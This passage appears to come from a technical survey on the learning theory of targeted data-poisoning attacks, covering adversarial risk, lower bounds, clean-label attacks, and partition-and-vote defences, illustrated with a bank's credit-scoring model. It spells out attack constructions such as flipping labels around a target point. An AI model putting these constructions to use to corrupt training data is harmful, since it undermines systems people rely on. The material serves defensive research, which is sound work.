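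Uniform stability does hold for every x and every sample, but a deterministic learner cannot satisfy it if its prediction on even one x depends on the data. Take two samples of the same size that lead to different predictions on x, and turn one into the other by replacing examples one at a time. At some step a single replacement must flip the prediction between 0 and 1, which changes the loss by the maximum amount. Bousquet and Elisseeff avoid this problem by applying their theory to real-valued functions and thresholding the function's value to get a classifier. Prediction stability averages over random samples, so it allows single replacements that flip the prediction, as long as few random samples lie within ηn edits of such a flip.

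### Learners that use random bits

A randomised learner can also respond gradually, by changing the probability of a label instead of the label itself. A_r is the learner with its random bits fixed to r. The adversarial risk has two versions, depending on whether the attacker sees r before editing the sample.

With private randomness, the attacker must choose S′ without seeing r, and the risk is

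E[ sup over S′ in B_η(S) of Pr_r( A_r(S′)(x) ≠ y ) ].

Here E is the average over S and (x, y), and "sup" means the largest value, or the least upper bound if there is no largest. The average over the random bits r is inside the supremum, so the attacker must use the same S′ for every r.

With public randomness, the attacker sees r first and may choose a different S′ for each value:

E_r E[ sup over S′ in B_η(S) of 1( A_r(S′)(x) ≠ y ) ],

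where 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The average over r is now outside. For each fixed r, A_r is a deterministic learner, and the public risk is the average of the adversarial risks of these learners. It can never be lower than the private risk, because an attacker who sees r can always ignore it. Gao and colleagues treat the public version as the default and call the private one weak. Hanneke and colleagues use a private version, in which the learner outputs a probability q of label 1 and incurs the loss |q − y|.

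Whether the randomness is private or public can make a great difference. Suppose that the bank with 101 identical files picks one record at random and predicts its label. With private randomness, five edits raise the share of wrong labels in the sample by 5/101, so the risk rises by about five percentage points. At p = 0.5 it goes from 50% to 55%, compared with 84% for the majority vote. When the labels are less evenly divided, however, the random pick has a higher clean risk than the majority vote. At p = 0.6 its clean risk is 48% and its private adversarial risk is 53%, which is worse than the majority vote's adversarial risk of 49%. With public randomness, the attacker sees which record the bank will pick and changes that one, so a single edit always causes a wrong prediction and the risk is 100%. This failure comes from how the learner uses its random bits, and Chornomaz and colleagues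 proved that a suitable redesign always gives the same guarantee with public bits as with private ones.

The private risk has a direct link to uniform stability. Dagan and Feldman (2019), in *PAC learning with stable and private predictions*, call a learner γ-uniformly stable if changing one example changes the probability of each label, at every point, by at most γ. Changing b examples then changes it by at most bγ, and so

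private adversarial risk ≤ clean risk + bγ.

For the random pick, γ is 1/101, which gives exactly the increase of 5/101. Dagan and Feldman mention protection against targeted poisoning only in passing, but their main theorem implies a substantial bound. Up to logarithmic factors, they obtain a γ-uniformly stable learner with clean excess error α from d/(γα) + d/α² examples. Given n examples, γ can therefore be about d/(nα), and an attacker with b = ηn edits adds about ηd/α to the error. The total excess error, α + ηd/α, is smallest when α = √(dη), where it is of order √(dη), provided that n is at least about 1/η.

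Chornomaz and colleagues extend the decomposition to randomised learners. For each S and x, they take the largest probability, over S′, that A_r(S) and A_r(S′) disagree on x when both use the same random bits r. The instability is the average of this probability over S and x. The upper bound on the adversarial risk still holds, and it is the bound they need for their learner. The lower bound, which they describe as trivial, can fail for private randomness. Consider a learner that predicts a fair random bit, but flips it whenever the sample contains an odd number of repayments. One edit can reverse the prediction for every r, so the instability is 100%, but the private risk is only 50% because each prediction is still a fair coin toss. This is the worst case, since the instability is never more than twice the private risk. With public randomness, the lower bound holds as before.

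### Computing time, hard attacks and unlucky samples

Adversarial risk does not measure how long a learner takes to run. Hanneke and colleagues study the lowest risk achievable with unlimited computing power, and a learner that reaches it may be too slow to use. But Gao and colleagues show that if an ordinary learner for H runs in polynomial time, their robust versions do too, as long as the budget grows no faster than n raised to some power below one.

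The adversarial risk also does not account for how hard it is to find a harmful S′. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* considers an attacker who flips labels until some linear classifier fits all the altered data and gives the target the desired label. Deciding whether fewer than a given number of flips is enough is NP-complete, so an efficient method for all cases would also solve many problems with no known efficient solution. The proof encodes one of these, the vertex cover problem of finding the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. Each point and each link becomes a training example, and the minimum number of flips needed equals the size of the smallest such set.

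This hardness is a weak defence because it concerns finding the exact minimum in the worst case, and an attacker with edits to spare does not need the minimum. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody showed that if a deterministic learner errs on a particular x with some constant probability over the draw of a clean sample, a polynomial-time attacker can raise that probability close to 1 by replacing on the order of √n examples with correctly labelled ones. The attacker only needs to run the learner, draw examples and look up correct labels, and it decides on each replacement without seeing later examples. Earlier work had shown only that attacks with such small budgets exist. The new result does not cover points on which the learner almost never errs, so hardness might still protect some of those.

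Finally, the adversarial risk is an average over samples, while a bank trains on only one. In the majority example with p = 0.6, the average of 49% combines two very different cases. In about 15% of samples, K lies between 46 and 55 and the attacker always wins. In about 85%, K is at least 56 and the attacker wins only when the borrower defaults, which happens 40% of the time.

Gao and colleagues instead define learnability in the PAC style, requiring the risk on the training sample to be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the learner's random bits. Blum and colleagues likewise define their attackable rate for a given training sample. A PAC-style guarantee implies an average risk of at most ε + δ. Conversely, if the average risk is ρ, Markov's inequality shows that at most a fraction ρ/ε of samples have a risk of ε or more. An average risk of 1% therefore allows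 the attacker to succeed every time on one sample in 100, or a tenth of the time on one sample in ten.

Even without an attacker, a learner with the best possible average error can come close to this limit. The one-inclusion graph algorithm, which Hanneke and colleagues use as a component of their robust learner, has an expected clean error of at most d/(n + 1) in the realizable setting. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) proves that for many classes, including intervals, some versions of the algorithm have an error of order d/(nδ) with probability about δ, which is as bad as Markov's inequality permits. In the paper's simplest case, where d = 1, roughly one in every 2n samples leads the algorithm to err on about half of the test points.

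## Lower bounds when a perfect classifier exists

If some classifier in H makes no errors, a learner's clean risk can fall to zero as the sample grows. Under a targeted attack with a fixed η, the adversarial risk cannot. Let H have VC dimension d and be non-trivial, a mild condition that every class with at least three classifiers meets. Hanneke and colleagues proved that for every learner and every η there is a realizable distribution on which the adversarial risk is at least

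min(ηd/32, 1/100)

at any sample size n ≥ 1/η. The bound holds even if the learner uses random bits that the attacker cannot see. A partition-and-vote learner has a risk of at most 42ηd, so the best achievable risk is of order ηd.

### Points too rare to protect

The proof uses a distribution with many rare points. The attacker has enough budget to replace all the training examples at any one of these points. Suppose that d ≥ 2 and ηd ≤ 0.32.

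1. Take d points v₁, …, v_d that H shatters. Give each of v₂, …, v_d probability η/2, and give v₁ the remaining 1 − η(d−1)/2.
2. Toss a fair coin for the label of each point. Some classifier in H fits the result perfectly, because H shatters the points.
3. Draw the sample and the test point x. With probability η(d−1)/2, x is one of the d − 1 rare points.
4. A rare x appears ηn/2 times in the sample on average. By Markov's inequality, it appears more than ηn times with probability at most 1/2. So with probability at least η(d−1)/4, x is rare and has at most ηn copies.
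5. In that case, let S₀ be the sample with every copy of x relabelled 0, and S₁ the sample with every copy relabelled 1. Both are within the attacker's budget.
6. The other records contain no information about the label of x, because the coin tosses were independent. S₀ and S₁ are also the same whichever label is true. If the learner predicts the same label for x from both samples, it is wrong with probability 1/2. If the two predictions differ, one of them is wrong, and the attacker submits the sample that leads to it.

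Averaged over the labellings, the attacker therefore wins with probability at least η(d−1)/4 × 1/2 = η(d−1)/8, so there is at least one labelling for which the probability is at least this high. For randomised learners, Hanneke and colleagues get a bound half as large, η(d−1)/16, which is at least ηd/32.

That last loss is avoidable. Suppose the learner predicts 1 with probability q₀ after training on S₀ and q₁ after training on S₁. The attacker can force an error probability of max(q₀, q₁) if the true label is 0, and 1 − min(q₀, q₁) if it is 1. These two probabilities average at least 1/2, so the lower bound η(d−1)/8 holds for randomised learners too.

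If ηd exceeds 0.32, the attacker can choose to use only part of the budget, as if η were 0.32/d, and the same argument gives a lower bound of 1/100. The cap of 0.32 is for convenience, since the distribution in step 1 exists whenever η(d−1) ≤ 2. At that limit, η(d−1)/16 equals 1/8.

The bad labelling depends on the learner. No single distribution can defeat every learner, because some learner ignores its data and always outputs the perfect classifier for that distribution. But there are only 2^d labellings, so for any learner at least one labelling must be bad at infinitely many sample sizes. Chornomaz and colleagues use this argument in the agnostic setting, and it also works here. Collecting more data from the same population therefore does not eventually remove the problem.

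When d = 1, step 1 leaves no rare points, so the proof uses non-triviality instead. A class is non-trivial if it has two classifiers that agree on some point x₁ and disagree on another point x₂. In the proof, x₂ has probability η/2, x₁ has the rest, and a coin toss decides which of the two classifiers is correct. Copies of x₁ carry no information about the toss, so the earlier argument still holds and gives a lower bound of η/16.

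The condition is necessary. Suppose H contains only two classifiers, which give opposite labels to every point. This class also has VC dimension 1, but every record, whatever its x, agrees with exactly one of the two classifiers. A learner that picks the classifier agreeing with most of the n records has zero adversarial risk for every η below 1/2.

### Twenty rare occupations

With 21 occupations, the earlier occupation example has d = 21. One occupation covers 90% of borrowers, and each of the other 20 covers 0.5%, which is η/2 for η = 1%. These rare occupations together make up 10% of test cases.

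The table compares the error that no learner can avoid on clean data with the error that the attacker in the proof can force on any learner. Both errors are averages over the random labellings.

| n | Edits | Average records per rare occupation | Unavoidable clean error | Error the attacker can force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.0% | at least 4.6% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 0.03% | at least 4.9% |
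| 10,000 | 100 | 50 | practically 0 | at least 5.0% |

With 100 records, the bank often has no record with the applicant's occupation, and most of the error would occur even without an attacker. With 10,000 records, the clean error has vanished, but the attacker can still erase what the bank has learned about any one rare occupation. In effect, the attacker keeps the bank's error at roughly its level when n was 1/η.

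For these values the theorem guarantees ηd/32, or 0.66%, and the intermediate bound η(d−1)/16 gives 1.25%. The attacker can actually force about 5% when n is large, which is four times the intermediate bound. Part of this gap is the avoidable factor of two. The other factor of two comes from Markov's inequality, which only shows that at most half of the rare test points have more than ηn copies. In a large sample almost none do, because the number of copies stays close to ηn/2.

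If a bank predicts the majority label for each occupation, the attacker can relabel all 50 or so records for the applicant's occupation, so the bank errs on the full 10%. The bank would do better to ignore those records and toss a private coin for every applicant with a rare occupation, which gives an error of 5% however the attacker edits the data. But the bank then has the same 5% error even when there is no attack.

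### Where the factor d comes from

An attacker who does not know the test point cannot do this much damage. For nasty noise, Bshouty and colleagues proved that no learner that outputs a deterministic classifier can guarantee an error below 2η for any non-trivial class. They also proved that a learner can achieve any error above 2η for every class of finite VC dimension. The dimension affects how many examples the learner needs, but not the error it can reach.

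Empirical risk minimisation achieves this. The true classifier makes no errors on S, and so at most ηn errors on S′. The learner picks a classifier h with the fewest errors on S′, so h also makes at most ηn errors there. Undoing the attacker's edits can add at most another ηn errors, so h makes at most 2ηn errors on the clean sample S. If n is large enough compared with d, the true error of h is at most slightly above 2η.

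Blanc explains the matching lower bound using two classifiers that differ only on one point of probability 2η. The sample contains about 2ηn copies of that point, all with the same label. The attacker flips half of these labels, so they look like fair coin tosses whichever classifier is correct. A deterministic classifier must still choose one label for the point, and its error is 2η if the other label is correct.

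A targeted attacker can use the same trick on many points. Suppose each of the d − 1 rare points has probability just under 2η. An untargeted attacker has enough edits to spoil the evidence about only one of them, but a targeted attacker can use the same budget on whichever one the learner will be tested on. With η = 1% and d = 21, rare points make up almost 40% of tests. For large n, any learner errs on at least half of these tests on average over the labellings, or almost 20% of all tests, and the majority rule errs on nearly all the tests on rare points. An untargeted attacker could raise the majority rule's error to only about 2%.

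Even a targeted attacker can only make empirical risk minimisation output classifiers with error at most about 2η, but the classifier can be different for each x. A point is at risk if at least one classifier with error this low mislabels it. For the income cutoff, the total probability of the points at risk is about 4η. For rare points that each have probability just under 2η, the total is nearly 2η(d−1). For linear classifiers, every point can be at risk.

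### Halfspaces and the price of PAC learning

Gao and colleagues proved a result that at first seems to contradict an upper bound of order ηd. It concerns homogeneous halfspaces, classifiers that label a point according to which side of a plane through the origin it lies on. In three dimensions this class has VC dimension 3. The conditions are as follows:

- The attacker may flip up to ηn labels, where η is any positive constant, however small.
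- The learner may be improper, but it must be a PAC learner for halfspaces when there is no attack.
- For a chosen σ > 0, the sample is large enough that the learner's clean error is at most ησ/6 with probability at least 1 − σ/2, on every realizable distribution.

There is then a realizable distribution on which, with probability at least 1 − √σ over the sample, the attacker can cause an error on at least a fraction 1 − √σ of test points. For example, with η = 1% and σ = 0.01, if the learner reaches a clean error of about 0.0017% with probability 99.5%, the attacker can cause errors on at least 90% of test points for at least 90% of samples. Both 90% bounds approach 100% as the learner becomes more accurate on clean data.

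The distribution puts half its probability on each of two horizontal circles of radius 1, at heights 1 and −1. Points on the upper circle have label 1, and those on the lower circle have label 0. To attack a point x on the upper circle, the attacker takes a short arc around x that has probability η/3, and the arc on the lower circle directly opposite it through the origin. The attacker flips every label in both arcs. Their total probability is 2η/3, so in a large sample the flips almost always stay within the budget.

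A tilted plane through the origin and the ends of the two arcs fits the altered labels perfectly. The poisoned sample therefore looks exactly like a clean sample from a different realizable distribution, in which the labels on the arcs are reversed. A PAC learner with enough data must learn that distribution almost perfectly, so it gives x the wrong label.

The attacker chooses the arc at random among those that contain x, so an improper learner cannot defeat the attack by making an exception for the arc's midpoint. Given the poisoned sample, x is equally likely to be anywhere in the flipped arcs, and a learner that is accurate on the altered distribution can be right about the true label at only a few of those places.

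For η = 0.1% and d = 3, however, the upper bound of 42ηd limits the adversarial risk to 12.6% at every sample size from 1,000 upwards. Both results are correct, because the partition-and-vote learner that achieves 12.6% is not a PAC learner. It trains each of its models on a block of about 143 examples, however large the whole sample is. Flipped arcs with a total probability of 0.067% are absent from about nine blocks in ten, so they rarely change the vote. For the same reason, the learner would miss a real feature of that size in clean data. Gao and colleagues point out that their proof implies this trade-off in general, so any learner that resists a fixed η must have an error of order η, however much data it has.

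This choice isn't necessary for every class. For the income cutoff, empirical risk minimisation is a PAC learner and leaves only about a 4η fraction of applicants open to attack.

Halfspaces are also much safer on some distributions than on the two circles. If the points are uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions, Gao and colleagues showed that empirical risk minimisation leaves at most about 5η√d of test points vulnerable when n is large. Two halfspaces whose boundaries meet at an angle θ disagree with probability θ/π, so the attacker can tilt the boundary by only about 2πη. The vulnerable points therefore lie in a narrow band around the true boundary, but in high dimensions this band can contain a large share of the points, because most of the sphere lies close to any plane through its centre. For any proper PAC learner, on 99% of large samples, 99% of test points are vulnerable to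 an attacker who can flip a fraction 20/√d of the labels, which is 2% when d is one million.

### Attacks that add only correct examples

So far the attacker has relied on false labels, but the clean-label attacker of Blum and colleagues can only add correctly labelled examples. The attackable rate is the share of test points on which such additions can force an error. It is at least the learner's ordinary error rate, because the attacker can choose to add nothing. A class is robustly learnable if some learner, given enough data, can make the attackable rate as small as desired with high probability.

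For empirical risk minimisation, adding correctly labelled examples can only shrink the set of classifiers that make no errors on the sample, and the true classifier always remains in that set. An attacker can therefore succeed only on points where the remaining classifiers disagree. For the income cutoff, these are the incomes between the highest recorded default and the lowest recorded repayment, and their probability shrinks like 1/n.

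For intervals, the candidates may disagree almost everywhere, and the outcome depends on which one the learner picks. The longest-interval learner can be attackable almost everywhere, while the shortest-interval learner's attackable rate equals its ordinary error. The shortest-interval rule extends to every class that is closed under intersection, meaning that the overlap of any two positive regions in the class is also a positive region in the class. The learner outputs the intersection of all positive regions consistent with the sample. This region never extends beyond the true one, and adding correctly labelled examples can only enlarge it, which can remove errors but not create them. Blum and colleagues also proved that every class of VC dimension 1 is robustly learnable, with 2 ln(1/δ)/ε examples sufficient for an attackable rate of ε with probability 1 − δ.

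Linear classifiers in two or more dimensions are not robustly learnable. In the three-dimensional proof, all points lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the true boundary is a plane at distance 1/2 from its centre. The plane cuts the sphere in a circle, which contains all the data, and every point on it has the same label, say 1. To attack a point x on this circle, the attacker draws a second circle of the same size that touches the first only at x. The second circle's other points lie on the other side of the true boundary and have label 0, so the attacker adds n random, correctly labelled examples from it.

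The learner now has two touching circles with n examples on each, one circle labelled 1 and the other 0. Either circle could be the true boundary, and the label of x depends on which one it is. If the true plane and its labelling are chosen at random, both are equally likely, and every learner errs on x with probability 1/2. More data does not help, because the attacker adds as many examples as the learner already has.

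The construction puts all the data exactly on the boundary, so the margin, the gap between the data and the boundary, is zero. With a positive margin, linear classifiers become robustly learnable, but the number of examples needed can be exponential in the dimension k. Blum and colleagues showed that, for a fixed margin and k > 256, every learner needs more than e^((k−1)/128)/(192ε) examples in the worst case, which exceeds 10¹⁴/ε when k = 5,000. The support vector machine, which chooses the boundary with the widest margin, needs exponentially many examples in k even if the attacker adds only one correct example. It is an optimal PAC learner on clean data, so this is another case where accuracy without an attack does not ensure robustness to one.

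Blum and colleagues proved that if a deterministic learner's attackable rate tends to zero uniformly over all realizable distributions, however slowly, then it falls at least as fast as a constant divided by n. The learner's ordinary error therefore also shrinks at the optimal rate in n, while many versions of empirical risk minimisation are slower by a factor of log n.

Adding correctly labelled examples can do some harm even if the attacker does not know the test point. Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026), in *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, showed that such an attacker can make every known optimal learner for binary classification perform worse than the optimal rate. Learners that rely on uniform convergence, meaning that sample errors are close to true errors for all classifiers in H at once, keep their guarantees. Empirical risk minimisation still has an error of at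 most about d/n, up to a logarithmic factor. In the touching-circles example, by contrast, a targeted attacker makes it err on half of all test points on average, at every sample size.

Blum and colleagues left open whether it would help to let the learner answer "I don't know" on a small share of inputs. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) considers this option for a learner that receives examples one at a time, when an adversary can insert any number of them.

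### A limited number of additions

If the attacker can add at most t examples, every class of finite VC dimension d becomes robustly learnable. Blum and colleagues showed that a partition-and-vote learner achieves an attackable rate of ε from dt/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. They also constructed, for arbitrarily large d, classes for which any learner needs on the order of dt/ε examples.

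The lower bound combines the touching circles with the rare points. The class uses d/5 separate spheres, each with a hidden circle of probability t/(8n). The remaining probability is on one irrelevant point. Each circle has about t/8 training examples on average, so the attacker can usually imitate all of them on a touching circle within budget. If n is less than 3td/(320ε), the expected attackable rate exceeds ε for some choice of circles and labels.

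The formula n = dt/ε is another form of the ηd rate. Solving for the error gives ε = dt/n, which equals dη when the attacker can add t = ηn examples. With d = 20, 10,000 records and 100 additions, dt/n is 0.2. Constants aside, linear classifiers fit the same formula. The attacker with two touching circles adds t = n examples, so dt/n is at least 1 and the formula gives no guarantee of protection.

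Blum and colleagues note that their learner works equally well if the added examples have false labels. Requiring correct labels therefore does not make the attacker fundamentally weaker in the worst case over classes of a given VC dimension. It can make the attacker much weaker for a particular class, such as intervals. There, an attacker who adds correctly labeled examples gains nothing against the shortest-interval learner, while one who can change labels can force an error of order η on every learner.

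## Splitting the sample and taking a vote

When a perfect classifier exists, no learner can guarantee an adversarial risk below the order of ηd. Learners can reach this order by limiting how much of their training a single edit can affect. The attacker can change only b examples, so if a model trains on a small part of the sample, that part often contains none of the changes.

### One random subsample

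The simplest defence, from Gao and colleagues, is to train on a random subsample of k = √(n/b) examples. With probability at least 1 − √(b/n), all of these examples are clean, and the model is then the same as it would have been without the attack.

Suppose an ordinary learner needs m examples to reach error ε with probability 1 − δ/2. The subsampling learner then reaches error ε under attack with probability 1 − δ, provided that n/b is at least m² and at least 4/δ². The first condition makes the subsample large enough, and the second keeps the chance of picking a poisoned example to at most δ/2. If a bank's usual method needs 100 records and δ is 2%, n must be at least 10,000b. The bank then needs 100,000 records to withstand ten edits and 100 million to withstand √n edits. If b is a fixed fraction of n, more data does not help, because n/b stays the same.

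The attacker must not see which examples the learner picks. Otherwise they can make all their edits in the subsample and replace it entirely whenever b is at least the cube root of n, so 22 edits are enough when there are 10,000 records.

For a fixed η, the learner can do better by choosing a different k. If its clean error on k examples is at most d/(k+1), its adversarial risk with private randomness is at most

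kη + d/(k+1),

because either the subsample contains a poisoned example or the model is as good as a clean one. The best k is about √(d/η), which gives a bound of about 2√(dη). With 7,000 records, ten edits and d = 3, the learner picks 46 records and its risk is at most 13%. But √(dη) is much larger than dη when dη is small. At dη = 0.0001, for example, the subsampling bound is 2%, which is 200 times dη.

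The loss comes from relying on a single model, which one poisoned example may ruin. A vote among many models can still be right when some are ruined.

### From one subsample to a vote

Levine and Feizi introduced partition and vote as a defence for neural networks. Their method, Deep Partition Aggregation, uses a hash function to assign each training example to one of many parts. It trains a separate model on each part and predicts the class with the most votes. Each example belongs to only one part, so inserting or deleting an example changes only one model.

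This requires each model to depend only on the contents of its part. Neural network training usually depends on random choices and the order of the data. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples within each part and fix the random seed. They use a different seed for each part, which makes the models less likely to make the same errors.

Their guarantee applies to individual predictions after the votes are counted, and does not bound in advance how many test points an attacker could target. Gao and colleagues proved such a bound for budgets that are a vanishing fraction of n. They split the sample into t = √(bn) parts of √(n/b) examples, the same size as their random subsample. With a million records and b = 100, there are 10,000 parts of 100 records, and the attacker can affect at most 1% of the parts.

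The proof has to allow for some bad models. Suppose that a model trained on one clean part has error above ε′ with probability at most δ′. Among thousands of parts, a few will probably produce such a model even without an attack. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent trials strays from its mean, shows that with high probability at most a fraction 2δ′ of the models are this bad. Averaged over test points, the share of wrong votes under attack is then at most

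2δ′ + ε′ + b/t.

The vote is safe at any test point where fewer than a third of the models are wrong. The share of test points where a third or more are wrong is at most three times the average share of wrong models. If ε′ and δ′ are both ε/12, and n/b is large enough that b/t is at most ε/12, the adversarial risk is at most ε.

Every PAC-learnable class therefore remains learnable under targeted attack if b/n tends to zero. If the base learner is deterministic, the vote uses no random bits that the attacker could see. However, the vote is improper even if each of its models is proper.

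### Reordering and repeated records

This argument assumes that the attacker cannot reorder the sample. Assigning each record to a part by hashing its content removes the assumption, but it sends identical records to the same part. If a third of a bank's borrowers have the same file and the same outcome, one part receives a third of the data.

Gao and colleagues solve this by numbering the copies of each record. The hash takes both the record and its copy number, so ten identical records can go to ten different parts. Shuffling the sample does not change the parts, since the copies are still numbered 1 to 10. Deleting one copy leaves copies 1 to 9, so only the part that held copy 10 changes. A replacement is a deletion followed by an insertion, so it changes at most two parts. The published proof counts only one part per replacement, but correcting this affects only the constants.

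Hashing also produces parts of unequal size. Gao and colleagues use t = 4√(bn) parts and train models only on those with at least n/(6t) examples. They show that, with high probability, at least a quarter of the parts are this large. The learner draws the hash function at random after the attacker has fixed D, so the attacker cannot choose a distribution that overloads one part. The attacker may see the hash function before editing the sample, because each edit still changes at most two parts.

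### Stable Partition and Vote

For a fixed η, parts of √(n/b) = 1/√η examples are smaller than they need to be. They keep the share of touched parts down to √η, but a majority vote can withstand any constant share below one half. Hanneke and colleagues therefore use parts of about 1/(7η) examples. Their algorithm, Stable Partition and Vote, takes a value of η and any base learner:

1. Cut the sample into t = ⌊7ηn⌋ consecutive parts of about 1/(7η) examples each, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Ignore any examples left over.
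2. Train the base learner on each part.
3. Predict the label that most of the t models give.

If the base learner has clean risk ε when trained on a sample the size of one part, the vote has adversarial risk at most 6ε whenever n ≥ 1/η.

1. **Clean votes.** Train the models on the clean sample S and let W be the share that mislabel the test point x. Each model errs with probability at most ε over the draw of S and (x, y), so the average of W is at most ε.
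2. **Markov's inequality.** A non-negative quantity with average ε is at least 1/6 with probability at most 6ε. So W < 1/6 with probability at least 1 − 6ε.
3. **Touched parts.** Each edit touches one part, so the attacker touches at most ηn of them. Since ηn ≥ 1, the number of parts is more than 7ηn − 1, which is at least 6ηn. The attacker therefore touches at most 1/6 of the parts.
4. **The vote under attack.** If W < 1/6, then after any edit within budget fewer than 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 of the models are wrong. The majority is still right.

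The condition W < 1/6 depends only on the clean sample and the test example. Once it holds, step 4 covers every sample in the ball B_η(S), so the proof does not need to treat the attacker's possible edits separately. The proof also does not require a perfect classifier, and Hanneke and colleagues use the same inequality for noisy labels.

The bound in terms of d uses the one-inclusion graph algorithm of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth. In the realizable setting, its expected clean error on m examples is at most d/(m+1). The algorithm takes the m training points together with x and lists every way H can label these m + 1 points. It links two labellings if they differ on exactly one point. If H allows both labels for x given the training labels, the two resulting labellings are linked, and the algorithm has to choose between them.

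It makes these choices for all links in advance, without using the labels, by pointing an arrow along each link towards the labelling it will choose. For a class of VC dimension d, the arrows can always be arranged so that at most d of them lead away from any one labelling. If each of the m + 1 points were the test point in turn, the algorithm would err only when an arrow led away from the true labelling, which happens at most d times. The points are independent draws from D, so each is equally likely to be the test point, and the expected error is at most d/(m+1).

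For example, with income cutoffs and the incomes 20, 50 and 65, the possible labellings are 000, 001, 011 and 111, which form a chain. If every arrow points to the right, at most one leads away from each labelling. Suppose the truth is 001. The algorithm mislabels 50 when it is the test point, but labels 20 and 65 correctly when each is the test point. Its error rate is therefore 1/3, which equals d/(m+1) for d = 1 and m = 2.

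With parts of 1/(7η) examples, the clean error of each model is at most 7ηd. Multiplying by six gives

adversarial risk ≤ 42ηd.

The size 1/(7η) may not be a whole number, but it can be rounded down because the 1 in m + 1 makes up for the lost fraction.

Suppose a bank compares a weighted sum of income and debts with a cutoff. These rules are the halfspaces in the plane, for which d = 3. With 7,000 records and ten edits, η is 1/700, so there are 70 parts of 100 records. The attacker can alter records in at most ten parts, or one in seven. Each model has a clean error of at most 3/101, just under 3%, and the adversarial risk is at most about 18%.

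### Choosing the size of the parts

Larger parts give more accurate models but fewer votes. We can find the best size by counting votes directly. With 70 parts, the attacker needs at least 35 wrong votes, counting a tie as an error. Ten edits can change at most ten votes, so at least 25 models must already be wrong on clean data. By Markov's inequality, this happens with probability at most 3/101 × 70/25, or 8.3%, which is less than half the general bound.

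The table repeats this calculation for other sizes, still with 7,000 records, ten edits and d = 3.

| Parts | Records per part | Clean error of each model, at most | Votes that must already be wrong | Adversarial risk, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 350 | 0.9% | 0 | no guarantee |
| 28 | 250 | 1.2% | 4 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 175 | 1.7% | 10 | 6.8% |
| 70 | 100 | 3.0% | 25 | 8.3% |
| 140 | 50 | 5.9% | 60 | 13.7% |
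| 700 | 10 | 27.3% | 340 | 56.1% |

If the sample is split into 20 parts, the attacker can force a tie even if every model would otherwise be correct. With 700 parts, the attacker has little influence, but the models are so inaccurate that the guarantee is worse than random guessing.

The best part size for a given η does not depend on n. At η = 1/700, the algorithm uses parts of 100 records whether the bank has 7,000 records or 7 million. More data adds models but does not make any of them more accurate. As the number of models grows, the vote's clean error approaches the share of applicants whom a model trained on 100 records gets wrong more than half the time. If the attacker were instead limited to ten edits in total, 7 million records would allow parts of 100,000, and the bound would fall from 18% to 0.018%.

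Levine and Feizi measured the effect of part size using two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. The accuracies below are for clean data.

| Data | Parts | Images per part | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% |
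| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% |

Smaller parts made both the models and the vote less accurate, and accuracy fell much more on CIFAR-10, where a network needs more images to learn anything useful. The vote was always more accurate than a typical model. The general bound does not imply this, since six times a model's error exceeds 100% in every row.

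The bound is cautious because Markov's inequality allows for the worst distribution of errors. For a fixed test point, models trained on separate clean parts err independently. If each of the bank's 70 models had a 3% chance of error on every applicant, the probability that 25 of them were wrong about the same applicant would be less than one in 10¹⁹. The attacker benefits when errors are concentrated on a few applicants whom each model gets wrong at least a third of the time. Applicants near the cutoff are the most likely to be misclassified this often.

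### How tight the bound is

The upper bound of 42ηd and the lower bound of ηd/32 differ only by a constant factor of 1,344. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to optimise either constant, and they list closing the gap as an open problem.

More careful counting closes much of the gap. In the table above, the best choice was 40 parts, four times the number of edits. In general, the learner cuts the sample into ⌊4ηn⌋ parts. The attacker then touches at most a quarter of them, so the vote can fail only if at least another quarter of the models are wrong on clean data. Each model's clean error is at most 4ηd, so by Markov's inequality the adversarial risk is at most 4 × 4ηd = 16ηd. For the lower bound, an attacker facing a large sample can use rare points of probability just under 2η to force an average error of about η(d−1) on any learner. For large d and n, the bounds differ by a factor of about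 16.

The exact constants are known for untargeted nasty noise. Bshouty and colleagues established 2η for deterministic classifiers, and Blanc established 3η/2 for randomised ones. No comparable result has settled the constant for targeted attacks. In 2025, Chornomaz and colleagues still cited the 2022 bounds for the realizable setting, and their own improvements are for the agnostic setting.

The bound 42ηd is vacuous once ηd exceeds 1/42, because it is then above 100%. With η = 1%, this happens from d = 3 onward. A learner that ignores its data and tosses a private coin has a risk of 50%, so the bound improves on a coin only if ηd is below 1/84. The constant 16 raises these limits to 1/16 and 1/32. No constant can remove them, because the lower bound shows that when ηd is large, some distributions leave every learner with a substantial risk.

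A large ηd does not necessarily put a particular bank in danger. In the earlier example with 20 rare occupations, d was 21 and η was 1%, so 42ηd was 882%. But the rare occupations made up only 10% of applicants, and a simple majority rule for each occupation limited the risk to about 10%.

Later work on partition and vote has mostly tried to make better use of each example. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) splits the data into smaller parts and uses each part to train several models. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) lists other variants, including bagging, which trains each model on an independent random subset, with guarantees that hold only with high probability.

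Such methods may have little room to improve on the basic rate. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs m clean examples to predict accurately, a sample of n examples can tolerate only on the order of n/m poisoned ones. Partition and vote reaches this order because it can form about n/m parts of sufficient size and still predict correctly when a constant share of them are poisoned. If the conjecture is true, Deep Partition Aggregation and Finite Aggregation are optimal up to a constant factor, provided they use the most data-efficient base learner.

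### Turning the vote back into a member of the class

A bank may want to publish a single scoring rule instead of a vote among 70 rules. A proper learner's output is easier to interpret and often faster to apply. Hanneke and colleagues therefore looked for a way to replace the vote with a single member of H that agrees with the majority wherever that majority is large enough.

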